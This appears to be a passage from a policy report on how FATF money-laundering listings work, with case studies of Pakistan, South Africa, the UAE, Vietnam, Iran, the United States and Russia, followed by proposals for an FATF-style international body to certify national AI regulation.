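The median understates how long the process takes because it leaves out countries still on the list. Going by the starting dates in the FATF's statement of 19 June, *grey list* (2026), Haiti and South Sudan had spent 64 months on the list by the end of October 2026, and Syria and Yemen had spent 200. The FATF decided in June 2014 that Syria and Yemen had completed their plans at a technical level, but the security situation has prevented it from sending a team to check. Since then, neither country has been able to get off the list by passing another law.

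At least 11 of the 18 countries now on the grey list, including Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait and Vietnam, had been on an FATF list in the 2010s and had left it. Some of those governments may have let their controls decay once the pressure stopped, as one would expect if they had acted only out of fear. But evaluations also became harder to pass, because the FATF adopted separate grades for effectiveness in 2013. A country could enact the laws it needed to leave the list in 2014 and then fail its next evaluation without having repealed any of them.

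### Morse's evidence on terrorist-financing laws

The best statistical evidence that listing changes laws comes from Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, which concludes that the FATF's listings significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime. Laws are easier to study than money flows because a law has a date and a text that researchers can compare with the standard.

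A listed country without such a law would normally have to pass one to complete its action plan. If listed countries adopted the law more often than unlisted ones, this shows that governments carried out the plan, but not why. They may have feared how banks or the United States would react, or used the technical help that often comes with a plan. The later dispute over Morse's banking figures barely weakens this result, because a government can pass a law to avoid a loss that would never have happened.

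### South Africa's 22 items

South Africa's evaluation came out in October 2021, after years in which associates of President Jacob Zuma had looted state companies and prosecutors had done little to stop them. The assessors found shortcomings on 20 of the 40 Recommendations and rated none of the eleven outcomes above moderate. In December 2022 the country enacted two laws, one of which amended five statutes, partly to identify the real owners of companies and trusts. The FATF still put it on the grey list two months later.

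Most of South Africa's remaining work was in enforcement. Its 22-item action plan required more investigations of serious money laundering, more prosecutions for terrorist financing and penalties for companies that concealed their owners. South Africa completed the items by June 2025, and the FATF removed it from the grey list that October. Because it is a full FATF member, it continues to work with the FATF on sustaining the reforms, whereas the three countries removed on the same day report to their regional bodies.

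Before the FATF listed South Africa, the research firm Intellidex forecast that the listing might cost less than 1% of GDP if the country reformed quickly, and up to 3% in a bad case. The actual cost is hard to isolate because 2023 was also the country's worst year of power cuts, which closed factories for hours a day.

South Africa is one of the better cases for the grey list, since the plan was long, much of it concerned results, and the government finished it in under three years. But Zuma had left office in 2018, and his successor had promised to rebuild the prosecution service before the assessors arrived. Officials therefore already had their own reasons to act, though the listing probably gave them a deadline to use against slow ministries. South Africa's next evaluation is due to reach the plenary in October 2027 and should show whether the prosecutions continued after the country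 left the list.

### Pakistan's two action plans

Pakistan was on the FATF's lists from 2012 to 2015, and the FATF put it back in June 2018. Its new action plan had 27 items, nearly all about terrorist financing, and Pakistan missed the final deadline in 2019. The pandemic then slowed the process, and in October 2020 the FATF let listed countries skip a report. Pakistan's parliament passed more than a dozen laws during 2020 to satisfy the plan. In June 2021, when one item was left, the FATF gave Pakistan an additional plan with seven items on money laundering. Pakistan finished both plans and left the list in October 2022, after 52 months.

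The last and politically hardest item of the first plan required Pakistan to show that it investigated and prosecuted senior leaders of terrorist groups under UN sanctions. One was Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, which India and the United States blame for the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. A Pakistani court convicted him of terrorist financing in February 2020, about a week before an FATF plenary. In 2022 another court convicted Sajid Mir, whom the United States accuses of planning the attacks. Pakistani officials had earlier said he was dead.

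India and the United States had demanded action against these men for a decade with little success. The convictions are therefore among the best evidence that a listing can change a government's behavior on something it cares about, and the timing of Saeed's conviction suggests that it was meant partly for the FATF. Pakistan also needed IMF loans and American goodwill in those years, so the list was not the only pressure on it.

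The economist Naafey Sardar, in a 2021 paper for the Pakistani think tank Tabadlab, estimated that FATF listings cost Pakistan $38 billion between 2008 and 2019, or roughly 1% of GDP a year, mostly through lower consumption, exports and foreign investment. The estimate depends on how Pakistan's economy would have grown without the listings, and in the same period the country suffered a financial crisis, severe power shortages and a domestic insurgency. The $38 billion is therefore safer to treat as a sign of what people in Islamabad feared than as a measurement.

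### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was on the grey list for less than two years, from March 2022 to February 2024. It had money to spend on reform and few domestic opponents. Before the listing, it had set up a central office to run the reforms and a special money laundering court in Dubai. It then imposed more fines, asked foreign governments for help in more cases, and pushed estate agents and gold dealers to report suspicious deals. *Gibraltar and UAE among countries removed from FATF grey list* (Payment Expert, 2024) reports that the FATF confirmed the progress on a visit.

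The listing had no obvious effect on foreign direct investment in the UAE, which rose from about $21 billion in 2021 to about $31 billion in 2023, according to UN figures. Investment might have grown even faster without the listing, since oil prices were high and wealthy Russians moved money to Dubai after the invasion of Ukraine, which began about a week before the listing. Still, finance ministers elsewhere are unlikely to conclude from Dubai's experience that the grey list ruins a financial centre.

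Critics doubted that the UAE's reforms had changed much. In June 2022 the Dubai police arrested two of the Gupta brothers, businessmen at the centre of South Africa's corruption scandal, but a Dubai court later refused to extradite them. In April 2024 the European Parliament opposed the Commission's first attempt to take the UAE off the EU's list. A month later, an international group of journalists published leaked property records showing that accused drug traffickers and people under sanctions owned homes in Dubai. Most of the records dated from 2020 to 2022, so they are better evidence of how much work remained when the UAE was listed than of what the reforms it completed in 2023 achieved.

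### Vietnam, on notice since October 2026

Nguyen's *Vietnam strives to be removed from money laundering grey list* reports that Vietnam joined the grey list in June 2023 with a plan of 17 actions over two years. Every deadline had expired by May 2025. A year later, the FATF still listed ten areas of unfinished work. Several were basic, such as defects in the money laundering offence and in the rules on checking customers. Officials still lacked a reliable way to find out who owned a company.

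A Vietnamese deputy prime minister signed a new national action plan against money laundering on 26 June 2026, a week after the FATF's statement, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Le Vietnam adopte un plan d'action contre le blanchiment d'argent* (2026). In August the National Assembly extended the money laundering law to crypto assets, in a package that 94.6% of its members supported, according to Viet Nam News' *Crypto assets added to anti-money laundering law* (2026).

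Even so, the FATF expressed significant concern about Vietnam's pace at its October plenary and will consider next steps if it sees no tangible improvement by its next meeting, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA. That meeting is due in February 2027. The next step could be a call for enhanced due diligence, which would put Vietnam in the same category as Myanmar.

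Vietnam may have been slow to reform partly because the grey list has done its economy so little harm. Foreign companies invested a record of about $25 billion there in 2024, its first full year on the list, as manufacturers moved production out of China. With investment that high, the government has little reason to fear another year of extra paperwork. The black list would be a more serious threat to an economy that depends on exports, and the February plenary will test whether that threat brings reform faster than three years on the grey list did.

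### Iran, where pressure has failed

The FATF first warned about Iran in 2007 and called for countermeasures in 2009. In June 2016, after the nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers, Iran accepted an action plan and the FATF suspended the countermeasures. Iran missed the plan's deadlines, and the FATF restored the countermeasures in full in February 2020. Iran sent four reports between January 2024 and August 2025 with no material change, according to the FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action*.

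Iran has since made small, mostly formal changes. In January 2026 it told the FATF that it had ratified the UN conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing, as the FATF had long demanded, but with reservations that the FATF considers far too broad. In September it reported a new framework for receiving other countries' requests to freeze assets. According to FIN-FSA, the October plenary called this limited progress and found that Iran had still not dealt with most of its 2016 plan. The FATF wants Iran to remove all exemptions from its terrorist financing offence. Iranian law has exempted groups that fight what Iran calls foreign occupation, and Iran funds several such groups, including Hezbollah.

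In the earlier inequality, the cost of reform *C* is enormous for Iran because it would have to outlaw part of its own foreign policy. The loss *L* from staying on the list is small because American sanctions already keep most foreign banks away, and would still do so if the FATF removed Iran. The FATF will consider suspending countermeasures if Iran ratifies and properly implements both conventions, but this reward is worth little while the American sanctions remain.

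Iran's case also limits what one can conclude from the countries that complied. Pakistan and South Africa had a lot of foreign business to protect, and the reforms did not threaten either government's survival. An AI list would probably be similarly weak against a country that hosts risky development as state policy and has already lost access to foreign chips.

### Laws on paper and results in practice

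Worldwide, laws have improved much more than results. In a 2022 report, the FATF put satisfactory compliance with its 40 Recommendations at 76%, up from 36% in 2012. Of the countries assessed, 52% had the necessary laws on companies' real owners, but only 9% were achieving the results the FATF expects. Nershi similarly reports that 96% of states are compliant or largely compliant with the requirement to make money laundering a crime, but that leaks such as the Panama Papers have shown banks and law firms routinely breaking the rules.

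Part of this gap is unsurprising. A parliament can copy a model law in a few weeks, but convicting a launderer requires investigators who can trace money through several companies, foreign authorities who respond to their requests, and a court with time to hear the case. A country that passed its law three years ago may not have had time to convict anyone.

The legal scholar Nkechikwu Azinge-Egbiri argues, less charitably, that some governments pass the laws only to avoid a listing and have no intention of using them. This fits the "rational myth" explanation. If a country's politicians and their friends profit from lax banks, a law that prosecutors never use would let them avoid a listing and keep those profits.

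Outsiders can't easily tell a government that can't enforce its laws from one that won't, and money and training would help only the first. South Sudan's entry in the FATF's June statement suggests some of both problems. After five years on the list, it still had no fully working financial intelligence unit, and the FATF urged the country's leaders to show commitment and support the agency in charge of the reforms.

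In her dissertation, Nershi studied enforcement without relying on governments' accounts of it by examining trades on cryptocurrency exchanges after countries adopted a new money laundering law for them. Suppose an exchange must collect a customer's details for any transfer of $1,000 or more. If customers who want to avoid the check believe that the exchange applies the rule, many will send $990 instead, and the records will contain an unusual number of trades just below the limit. Nershi used this clustering, among other evidence, to compare countries and found that they varied in how strictly they enforced the law. She concludes that current evaluations, including international ones, don't measure enforcement adequately. A government can't easily fake clustering for visiting assessors, but it is indirect evidence, since people may choose round numbers or small trades for innocent reasons.

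### The FATF's reply

The FATF responds to complaints that countries comply only on paper by grading results as well as laws. Its recent action plans require Bolivia, Kenya, Laos and Nepal to increase their investigations and prosecutions of money laundering, and a new statute would not meet that requirement.

This improves on the first lists, when a country could get most of the way off by amending its laws. But a government can produce prosecutions for show. A country with ten money laundering cases a year might bring 60 by charging couriers and small-time fraudsters while leaving alone the bankers who handle bribes for ministers. The FATF tries to prevent this by asking for cases "in line with" a country's risks. Bolivia, for example, has to pursue other serious crimes as well as corruption and drug trafficking. Pakistan could not complete its first plan by prosecuting minor defendants,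 because one item specified senior leaders.

Even a genuine increase in prosecutions is ambiguous. If a country convicts twice as many launderers, its police may have become better at catching them, or there may be twice as many to catch. A fall in convictions may mean less laundering or less effort by prosecutors. Assessors can use case files and interviews to judge which explanation is more likely, but the grade is still a judgment about how well the authorities work.

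### Whether money laundering falls

No study cited here establishes that listing a country reduces money laundering there, and the available figures are too crude to settle the question. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7% of world GDP, and that authorities seized less than 1% of criminal money. Europol, the EU's police agency, later estimated that European authorities confiscated about 1% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014. The FATF approved new guidance in October 2025 because recovery of criminal assets was still low worldwide.

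Low seizures don't prove that the system fails, because the laws are also supposed to deter crime. Some people may never steal the money because they can't think of a safe way to spend it, and they don't appear in any statistics. An error of a few tenths of a percentage point in the estimate of laundered money would also be far larger than the effect of listing a country like Namibia. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in a 2018 article that nobody could properly evaluate the system without better data, and the FATF's evaluations had not supplied it.

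The price of laundering may be a more useful measure than the amount laundered. If tighter controls make laundering harder or riskier, launderers should charge more, and a researcher could compare their fees in a country before and after a listing. Some of these fees can be found in court records and undercover operations. The evidence from the United States is discouraging, as investigators there have reported that Chinese brokers launder drug money for Mexican cartels for 1 or 2%, well below what older networks charged. The brokers sell the dollars to Chinese customers evading China's limits on moving money abroad, and take payment in China, so much of the money never has to cross a border through a bank.

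## Which countries are listed, which are spared, and who bears the side effects

The FATF has never put the United States or any other G7 country on either of its present lists, even though the brokers who launder drug money for 1 or 2% work in the United States. Most of the countries it has listed since 2010 are poor or middle-income, and few had their own seat at the plenary that listed them. Critics see bias in this, while the FATF answers that these countries had the weakest controls. The grades mostly support the FATF, but they measure the quality of a country's controls, not the amount of criminal money that passes through it.

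### Who has been on the lists

By October 2024 the FATF had publicly named 112 jurisdictions, according to a count that SAMIFIN reproduces, which appears to include a country again each time it returns to a list. Eight more joined the grey list over the next two years, making about 120 listings. Six of these were of FATF members: Greece, Argentina, Iceland, South Africa and, twice, Türkiye. The FATF's membership page (2026) shows 38 countries and territories, including Russia, so members make up nearly a fifth of the network but only about 5% of the listings.

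| Jurisdictions on the grey list | October 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 24 | 18 |
| FATF members | 1 (South Africa) | 0 |
| High-income, by the World Bank's classification | 3 (Bulgaria, Croatia, Monaco) | 2 (British Virgin Islands, Kuwait) |
| Least developed countries | 9 | 6 |
| African countries | 14 | 4 |

Five of the 18 now listed are in the Middle East, while Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Asia and the Pacific have four each. Bosnia and Herzegovina is the only one in Europe. The number in Africa fell sharply because ten countries there completed their plans and none joined the list. The drop may partly reflect a gap between evaluation rounds, so it could reverse.

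South Africa is the only African country that belongs to the FATF in its own right. RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, objects that the others must carry out decisions in which they have little say. The FATF has begun to respond by agreeing in February 2026 to give the regional bodies more voice in its work (FATF 2026) and by setting up a purely consultative group in June in which their chairs advise its president.

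Some critics overstate how far the lists spare developed countries. Afronomicslaw's *Symposium on IFFs*, a legal critique, says that no developed nation was on either list in 2023, but Croatia joined the grey list that June and Bulgaria in October. Iceland and Malta had each spent about a year on it earlier.

A more careful complaint is that the grades themselves may be biased. *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (2024), a paper for a conference hosted by the Central Bank of The Bahamas, describes a "striking pattern" in which large, wealthy, white-majority countries receive better assessments, and raises the question of whether the difference is justified. Some of it probably is, because rich countries can pay for more investigators, courts and computer systems. The Bahamas also has a grievance, since the FATF listed it in 2000 and again in 2018. But assessors come mostly from governments,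 and they could easily rate a legal system too highly because it resembles their own.

Vixio's *Data Dive*, an analysis by a company that sells regulatory data, added up all 51 grades for each country and found several with poor scores that were not on the grey list. This doesn't prove favouritism, because a country with bad grades can also stay off the list by fixing its problems during the observation year or by having a financial sector too small to get priority. Outsiders can't easily check which explanation applies. U4's *The participation of low and middle-income countries in the Financial Action Task Force* notes that the FATF holds many meetings behind closed doors and doesn't usually publish detailed reports of its plenaries.

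### Where the money is laundered

The largest known money-laundering cases run through rich countries. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion, much of it suspicious, passed through the Estonian branch of Copenhagen-based Danske Bank. Britain's National Crime Agency considers it a realistic possibility that criminals launder more than £100 billion a year through Britain or companies registered there. In December 2021 Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, said there was a good argument that the United States was the best place to hide and launder stolen money.

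These are rough figures and one politician's judgment, but they fit how laundering works. A corrupt minister who has stolen $100 million usually wants to keep it somewhere with safe banks, reliable courts and expensive houses. He may have stolen it in a poor country and may hold it through a company registered in a small offshore centre, but the money often ends up in London, New York or Dubai.

Other rankings put the risk in poorer countries. The Basel Institute on Governance (2022) placed more than 60% of the countries it scored in Sub-Saharan Africa in its high-risk category. But the institute's index draws heavily on FATF evaluations, so it does not independently support the FATF's choices.

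A country with good controls can still let through more criminal money than one with bad controls. Suppose criminals try to move $50 billion a year through a large financial centre that stops half of it, and $200 million through a small country that stops none. The small country would get worse grades, but perfect controls there would stop only $200 million, while raising the large centre's success rate from 50% to 51% would stop another $500 million. The small country would matter more if launderers moved there whenever the large centre tightened its rules, which is the FATF's original reason for caring about the laxest country.

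### The United States and company ownership

In 2016 the FATF gave the United States the lowest grade for effectiveness on company ownership, because officials often could not find out who owned an American company. Congress responded with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their real owners to FinCEN. The act became law on 1 January 2021, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, 2026). Companies began reporting in January 2024, and two months later the FATF raised the US grade for its ownership rules from non-compliant to largely compliant.

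The improvement did not last. In March 2025, after about 15 million domestic reports had come in, the Treasury exempted American companies and Americans who own foreign companies from the requirement. In August 2026 FinCEN made both exemptions permanent. It has since asked the National Archives for permission to delete the reports that exempt companies had already filed.

The FATF published its new evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. According to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion article that quotes the report at length, nine of the eleven outcomes are rated high or substantial, and 30 of the 40 Recommendations are rated compliant or largely compliant. The rating for company ownership is again low. Supervision outside the financial sector is also rated low, because lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that set up companies still lack comprehensive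 duties to check their clients. The original ownership reporting rule would have covered some 32 million companies, but the FATF estimates that the narrowed rule covers 11,667 foreign companies a year.

By the numbers Pycraft reports, the United States' grades would not have sent an ordinary country to the review group. It has ten weak grades on the Recommendations, where the trigger is 15, and two low outcomes, where the trigger is six. The two Recommendations on ownership are not among the six core ones, so the FATF can treat a country with almost no ownership register as a good performer overall. It is therefore quite possible that the United States avoided review without any diplomat asking for special treatment.

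The contrast between the United States and Kuwait is still awkward. The FATF grey-listed Kuwait with three items left to address, including keeping its register of company owners accurate, just after the United States had removed nearly all of its companies from its own register. The FATF's reason for treating them differently is that Kuwait's earlier grades were worse across the board, but the missing American data could hide far more money.

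The roadmap for the United States includes removing the exemption for Americans. If the US government refuses, the FATF can eventually issue a public statement against it. Such statements can work on a rich country. In June 2014 the FATF publicly criticised Japan for failing to pass promised laws, and Japan's parliament passed them that November. But Japan's government had no strong objection to the laws, while the US government deliberately removed its own rule. On 6 November, before the report came out, the Treasury presented the report as recognition of an effective system.

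A listing would probably not hurt the United States much either, because hardly any bank in the world can give up dollar payments. A New York bank, by contrast, can close a Kenyan bank's account and lose only a few thousand dollars.

### Russia and the need for consensus

The FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, saying that Russia's actions ran counter to the FATF's core principles. Russia remains suspended, and Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to blacklist it, but it has never been on either of the current lists.

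The FATF had little basis for listing Russia under its ordinary procedure. Russia had scored fairly well in its 2019 evaluation, and invading a neighbour isn't one of the triggers. Governments could have nominated Russia by arguing that it had stopped cooperating with foreign investigators or was helping North Korea and Iran evade sanctions. But the FATF needs consensus for a public statement, and its members include China, India, Brazil, South Africa and Saudi Arabia, all of which have kept doing business with Russia. Bloomberg reported in May 2023 that Russia had warned India that a listing could endanger their defence and energy deals.

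The plenary is closed, so nobody outside it can say for certain who objected, but the outcome fits the interests of Russia's trading partners. Suspension keeps Russia out of meetings without affecting them. If FATF had black-listed Russia, it would have told banks in Mumbai and Shanghai to check every Russian payment, which India and China had good reason to prevent.

The European Commission, which doesn't need India's agreement, announced in December 2025 that it was adding Russia to its own list. A powerful bloc can thus list a country when the FATF can't, but the listing binds only the bloc's own banks.

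Allies in the plenary can't always keep a country off the list. In February 2018 Pakistan's foreign minister announced that the country had won a three-month reprieve from listing, reportedly with support from China, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections within days, and FATF added Pakistan to the grey list in June. Consensus protects a country only while another member is willing to keep objecting on its behalf. A large trading partner that sells oil and weapons can expect that help for longer.

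### The FATF's defence against the charge of bias

FATF membership or wealth alone doesn't keep a country off the grey list. Türkiye and South Africa, which belong to both the FATF and the G20 group of large economies, each spent more than two years on it. The FATF has also listed wealthy financial centres with influential allies, including Panama, the Cayman Islands, Malta and the United Arab Emirates.

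The FATF has also admitted that its old process fell heavily on poor countries. IFC Review's *A united front*, which argues the FATF's case, says that over a third of the least developed countries have been on the grey list. The article presents the 2024 criteria, which prioritize richer countries and large financial sectors, as the remedy.

The mix of listed countries has changed little since October 2024. Eight countries have joined the list since then, none of them an FATF member. Two were high-income (the British Virgin Islands and Kuwait), two were least developed (Laos and Nepal), and the others were Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq and Papua New Guinea. The number of least developed countries on the list fell from nine to six, but their share fell only from 38% to 33% because the whole list shrank.

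This is not yet a fair test of the new criteria, because all eight countries were evaluated in the previous round. Belgium and Malaysia were the first countries evaluated in the new round. Even if the plenary had sent either to the review group immediately, the observation year would have only just ended by the October 2026 plenary. The new criteria could start to change the list in 2027.

The criteria are unlikely to affect the largest financial centres, however, because they only rank countries that have already hit a trigger. A country that hits none, which seems to be the case for the United States, is not ranked, however large its banks are. The FATF could change this by adding a trigger for countries that have a very large financial sector and a low grade on one outcome, but its members would have to agree to a rule aimed at some of them.

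### Charities restricted in the FATF's name

In Recommendation 8, the FATF asks states to stop terrorists from using charities to raise or move money. A government that already dislikes some charities can cite the recommendation as a reason to control them.

In December 2020 Türkiye passed a law whose title refers to the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but only a few of its 43 articles concerned that subject. Others let the interior minister suspend charity officials facing terrorism charges, provided for annual inspections, and tightened the rules on raising money online. Turkish prosecutors had brought terrorism charges against many journalists, lawyers and campaigners, so the suspension power could affect many people who had not financed weapons. The government defended the law as a response to Türkiye's 2019 FATF evaluation.

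Amnesty International argued in 2021 that Türkiye had exploited its FATF evaluation to target civil society. The FATF had asked for checks focused on charities at real risk, not wide powers over all of them. Türkiye had already closed more than a thousand associations by decree after the failed coup of 2016, so it didn't need the evaluation in order to act harshly, but the evaluation gave it a more respectable reason to do so.

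The FATF put Türkiye on the grey list in October 2021 despite the law, and then urged it not to disrupt legitimate charities. It removed Türkiye in June 2024, although it was still asking the government to focus its supervision of charities on risk.

Uganda, which joined the grey list in February 2020, froze the bank accounts of several civil society groups that December, weeks before a presidential election. Officials cited suspected terrorist financing. Two of the groups had been preparing to observe the vote. The authorities unfroze their accounts the following February.

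### Remittances and aid payments

When a bank drops a money-transfer firm, families who have done nothing wrong bear the cost. Suppose a nurse in London sends her mother $200 a month through a firm that charges 6%. If the bank closes that firm's account and the only remaining firm charges 9%, the nurse pays $6 more each month, or $72 a year, which could buy several weeks' food in a poor country.

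Somalia is the best-known example of de-risking. Barclays decided in 2013 to close the account of Dahabshiil, the largest firm sending money there, and in 2015 a Californian bank closed the accounts of many Somali transfer firms in the United States. But Somalia has never been on the FATF's grey list. The banks were reacting to American and British money laundering rules, the risk of fines and the presence of the terrorist group al-Shabaab. Cases like this show the effects of de-risking but are poor evidence of how much a listing adds to it.

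Aid organisations have similar trouble. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, a group that represents American non-profits, found that two-thirds of those working abroad had difficulty with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, affecting 37%, and 42% said they carried cash when money could not get through in time. Banks' caution had thus pushed lawful money into cash, which is harder to trace than a bank transfer and which the FATF wants countries to watch more closely. The survey doesn't separate listed countries from others, and US sanctions probably caused many of the delays.

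The FATF does try to limit such harm in its listings. ANI's *FATF Updates High-Risk Jurisdictions List* (2026) reports that the FATF told countries to make extra checks on Myanmar without disrupting humanitarian aid or legitimate trade. But a bank can ignore that instruction without penalty. Its regulator may fine it for letting through a payment that reaches an armed group, but nobody fines it for delaying a shipment of medicine.

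Evidence on the wider economic harm is mixed, and researchers who worked on the same study interpret it differently. The 177-country study of growth and aid found that some effects seemed to change after 2016. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (Morris, 2024) suggests that markets had come to expect listed countries to get off the list, and that the results should give the FATF "some comfort". *Kenya's greylisting for weak action on money laundering and terrorism financing*, an article in The Conversation by one of the study's co-authors, stresses instead that negative correlations with growth and aid continue, and that smaller economies are often hit harder.

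### What the FATF has corrected

In 2021 the FATF began studying four unintended consequences of its standards: de-risking, people shut out of banking, undue pressure on charities, and abuses of legal rights. In a summary published that October, it accepted that governments had misused its standards and attributed de-risking to several causes, including low profits. The study reviewed existing evidence, so it gives little idea of how many people each problem affects or how much a listing contributes.

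Several changes to the standards followed.

- In November 2023 the FATF rewrote Recommendation 8 to require focused and proportionate measures for charities, based on risk.
- In 2025 it revised Recommendation 1, on matching controls to risk, to encourage simpler checks where the risk is low, so that more poor people can open accounts. It also issued new guidance on financial inclusion.
- In June 2026 the FATF changed Recommendation 6, on freezing terrorists' assets, so that sanctions do not block money, goods or services needed for humanitarian aid.

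The FATF's standard on sanctions did not include the exemption until June 2026, three and a half years after the UN Security Council adopted it in December 2022. The exemption is narrow. It lets an aid group pay for food in an area controlled by a sanctioned organisation without breaching the asset freeze, but a bank can still refuse it as a customer because the group works in Yemen and its account takes too much staff time.

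All three corrections clarify what the standards should mean, but governments must then change their own laws and guidance, which takes much longer than a listing takes to affect banks. Stronger incentives would help, such as keeping a country on the list until it repeals restrictions on charities that go beyond the standard. That would have delayed Türkiye's exit and might have made its government reconsider the law.

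### When powerful states write the list

The United States avoided listing because its grades were never poor enough to meet the triggers, while Russia seems to have had enough support among members to prevent consensus. A body that copied the FATF would probably let powerful countries escape in both ways, since its powerful founding members would help write the triggers and sit in the plenary.

An AI body modelled on the FATF would mainly affect middling countries that have some foreign business to lose and few allies to protect them. Listing them could still be useful if the danger came from those countries. But the states able to found such a body would probably include some that host the leading AI developers, and a model released from one of those states could do more harm than anything built in the listed countries.

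Published grades could partly make up for this. The FATF did not list the United States, but it publicly gave the country the lowest possible grade on ownership, and American critics can use that report in Congress and the courts. An AI body could publish every member's grades and set a separate trigger for listing, based on whatever its members considered most dangerous, that applied regardless of a country's other grades. It could also reverse the voting rule, so that a listing recommended by assessors took effect unless all members agreed to stop it. The World Trade Organization adopts the rulings of its dispute panels in much this way. Powerful states accepted that rule in 1994 because each expected to win cases as well as lose them. They would have less reason to accept it for a list if they expected only other countries to appear on it.

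An AI list would also need safeguards against governments that use it as an excuse for repressive measures. A ministry told to improve its oversight of AI could demand access to private messages or require every programmer to hold a licence, then cite the rating as its reason, much as Türkiye cited its evaluation. The assessors could lower a country's grade for such measures, but to protect the people targeted, they would have to do so before the measures became law.

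## AI governance proposals that borrow from the FATF

Since 2023, researchers, think tanks and a former chair of one of the FATF's working groups have proposed AI governance bodies modelled partly on the FATF. The most detailed proposal keeps the FATF's country reviews but would have governments ban trade in AI with countries that fail, instead of relying on private firms to act on the results.

### The International AI Organization

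In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries whose AI regulation meets a common standard. They call this jurisdictional certification because the IAIO would assess a country's regulation and leave the oversight of individual companies and models to that country's regulator. The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, not systems that states build for military or intelligence use.

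To earn a certificate, a country would need suitable laws and regulators able to enforce them. Trager and colleagues expect that the organization would also look at results, as the FATF does with its eleven immediate outcomes. In their sketch of a standard, each country would license three things:

- the development and release of any model whose training takes more than, for example, 10²⁴ calculations
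- companies that use more than a set amount of compute for training
- data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips

Suppose a developer in Canada wants to train a model above the limit. It would have to tell the Canadian regulator in advance what data and hardware it planned to use, and either the developer or an outside tester would assess the dangers. No data centre could rent it the chips without a licence. The IAIO would check whether the Canadian regulator actually refused licences and penalised companies that trained without one, but would normally have no contact with the developer.

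Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement mainly to protect secrets. An international inspector who examined a frontier model closely enough to judge its safety might also learn how to build one, so the developer's home government would probably refuse access. But a government would then be supervising some of its own most valuable companies, and the IAIO would depend heavily on what that government chose to show it. FATF assessors have a similar problem, but they can interview a bank's staff without an official in the room, and the IAIO would need a comparable power.

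The proposal doesn't solve the problem of powerful states. Trager and colleagues are unsure whether the IAIO should belong to the United Nations, because they think the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. One option is to reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. This might persuade those countries to join, but they would then help supervise the body that judges them.

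### Trade bans and the enforcement clause

A certificate would matter because certified countries would restrict trade with uncertified ones. They could bar any AI product whose supply chain included an uncertified country. A Spanish hospital, for example, could then buy diagnostic software from a certified country only if the model inside it had also been trained in one. Certified countries could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI products to uncertified ones. A certificate would be necessary for such exports but not sufficient, so the United States could still refuse to sell chips to a certified rival.

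Aviation already has a similar system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if it finds that their government's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. An airline that wants to fly to the United States therefore has a strong reason to press its government for better inspections, much as a bank in a grey-listed country may ask for stricter laws.

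Governments often fail to carry out sanctions they have agreed on, because each would rather let the others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest a clause making enforcement a condition of certification. After some lead time, a country would lose its certificate if it had not written the trade restrictions into its own law.

Suppose a certified country earns $300 million a year from AI trade with an uncertified neighbour and $20 billion from AI trade with other certified countries. Without the clause, it would be tempted to keep trading with the neighbour and leave enforcement to others, but the clause would put the $20 billion at risk if it did. But if the largest members left and its AI trade with the rest fell to $200 million, it would do better to leave too. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few key markets left, others could follow in a cascade. The clause would also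 make the agreement harder to launch, since governments would have to commit to the bans in advance.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the regime and let its trade restrictions draw in others. The FATF also began with a small group of rich countries. But a small group would have to include enough of the market to make exclusion costly, and it would probably need the United States as a member.

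The import ban would be hard to apply as broadly as the proposal suggests. It covers goods whose supply chains "embody" AI from uncertified countries, and one version would apply to any AI used in developing a product. If a toy maker in a certified country used a model from an uncertified one to design a box, a customs officer could not tell by looking at the box, and few people would want the officer to stop the shipment. Governments would probably have to limit the ban to AI systems and to products that depend on them for something important.

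A trade ban also hurts the country that imposes it. A bank loses little by closing one foreign bank's account, but a country that bans a popular AI product takes it away from every business that uses it, and those businesses will lobby for an exemption.

Trager and colleagues cite a study by Steven Hoffman and others as evidence that trade penalties work. It found that treaties were more likely to achieve their aims if they had enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance. Trager and colleagues also note that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold, and that compliance with the FATF's Recommendations has risen sharply. Better aircraft explain much of the improvement in aviation, and the FATF figure measures laws rather than the amount of money laundering. The treaty study is more directly relevant, though countries that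 accept strong enforcement may already have been more willing to comply.

### Monitoring companies for small states

Many countries could not afford a regulator able to test frontier models. If their governments asked, the International AI Organization (IAIO) would monitor companies directly. Its experts would do the technical work, while each government would still impose any penalties in its own country. It would avoid the cost of building an agency, keeping it up to date and protecting the companies' secrets from hackers.

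The service would also make small states' oversight more believable. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to those of a lift company. People would have less confidence in a lift if the sign said that the building's owner had inspected it.

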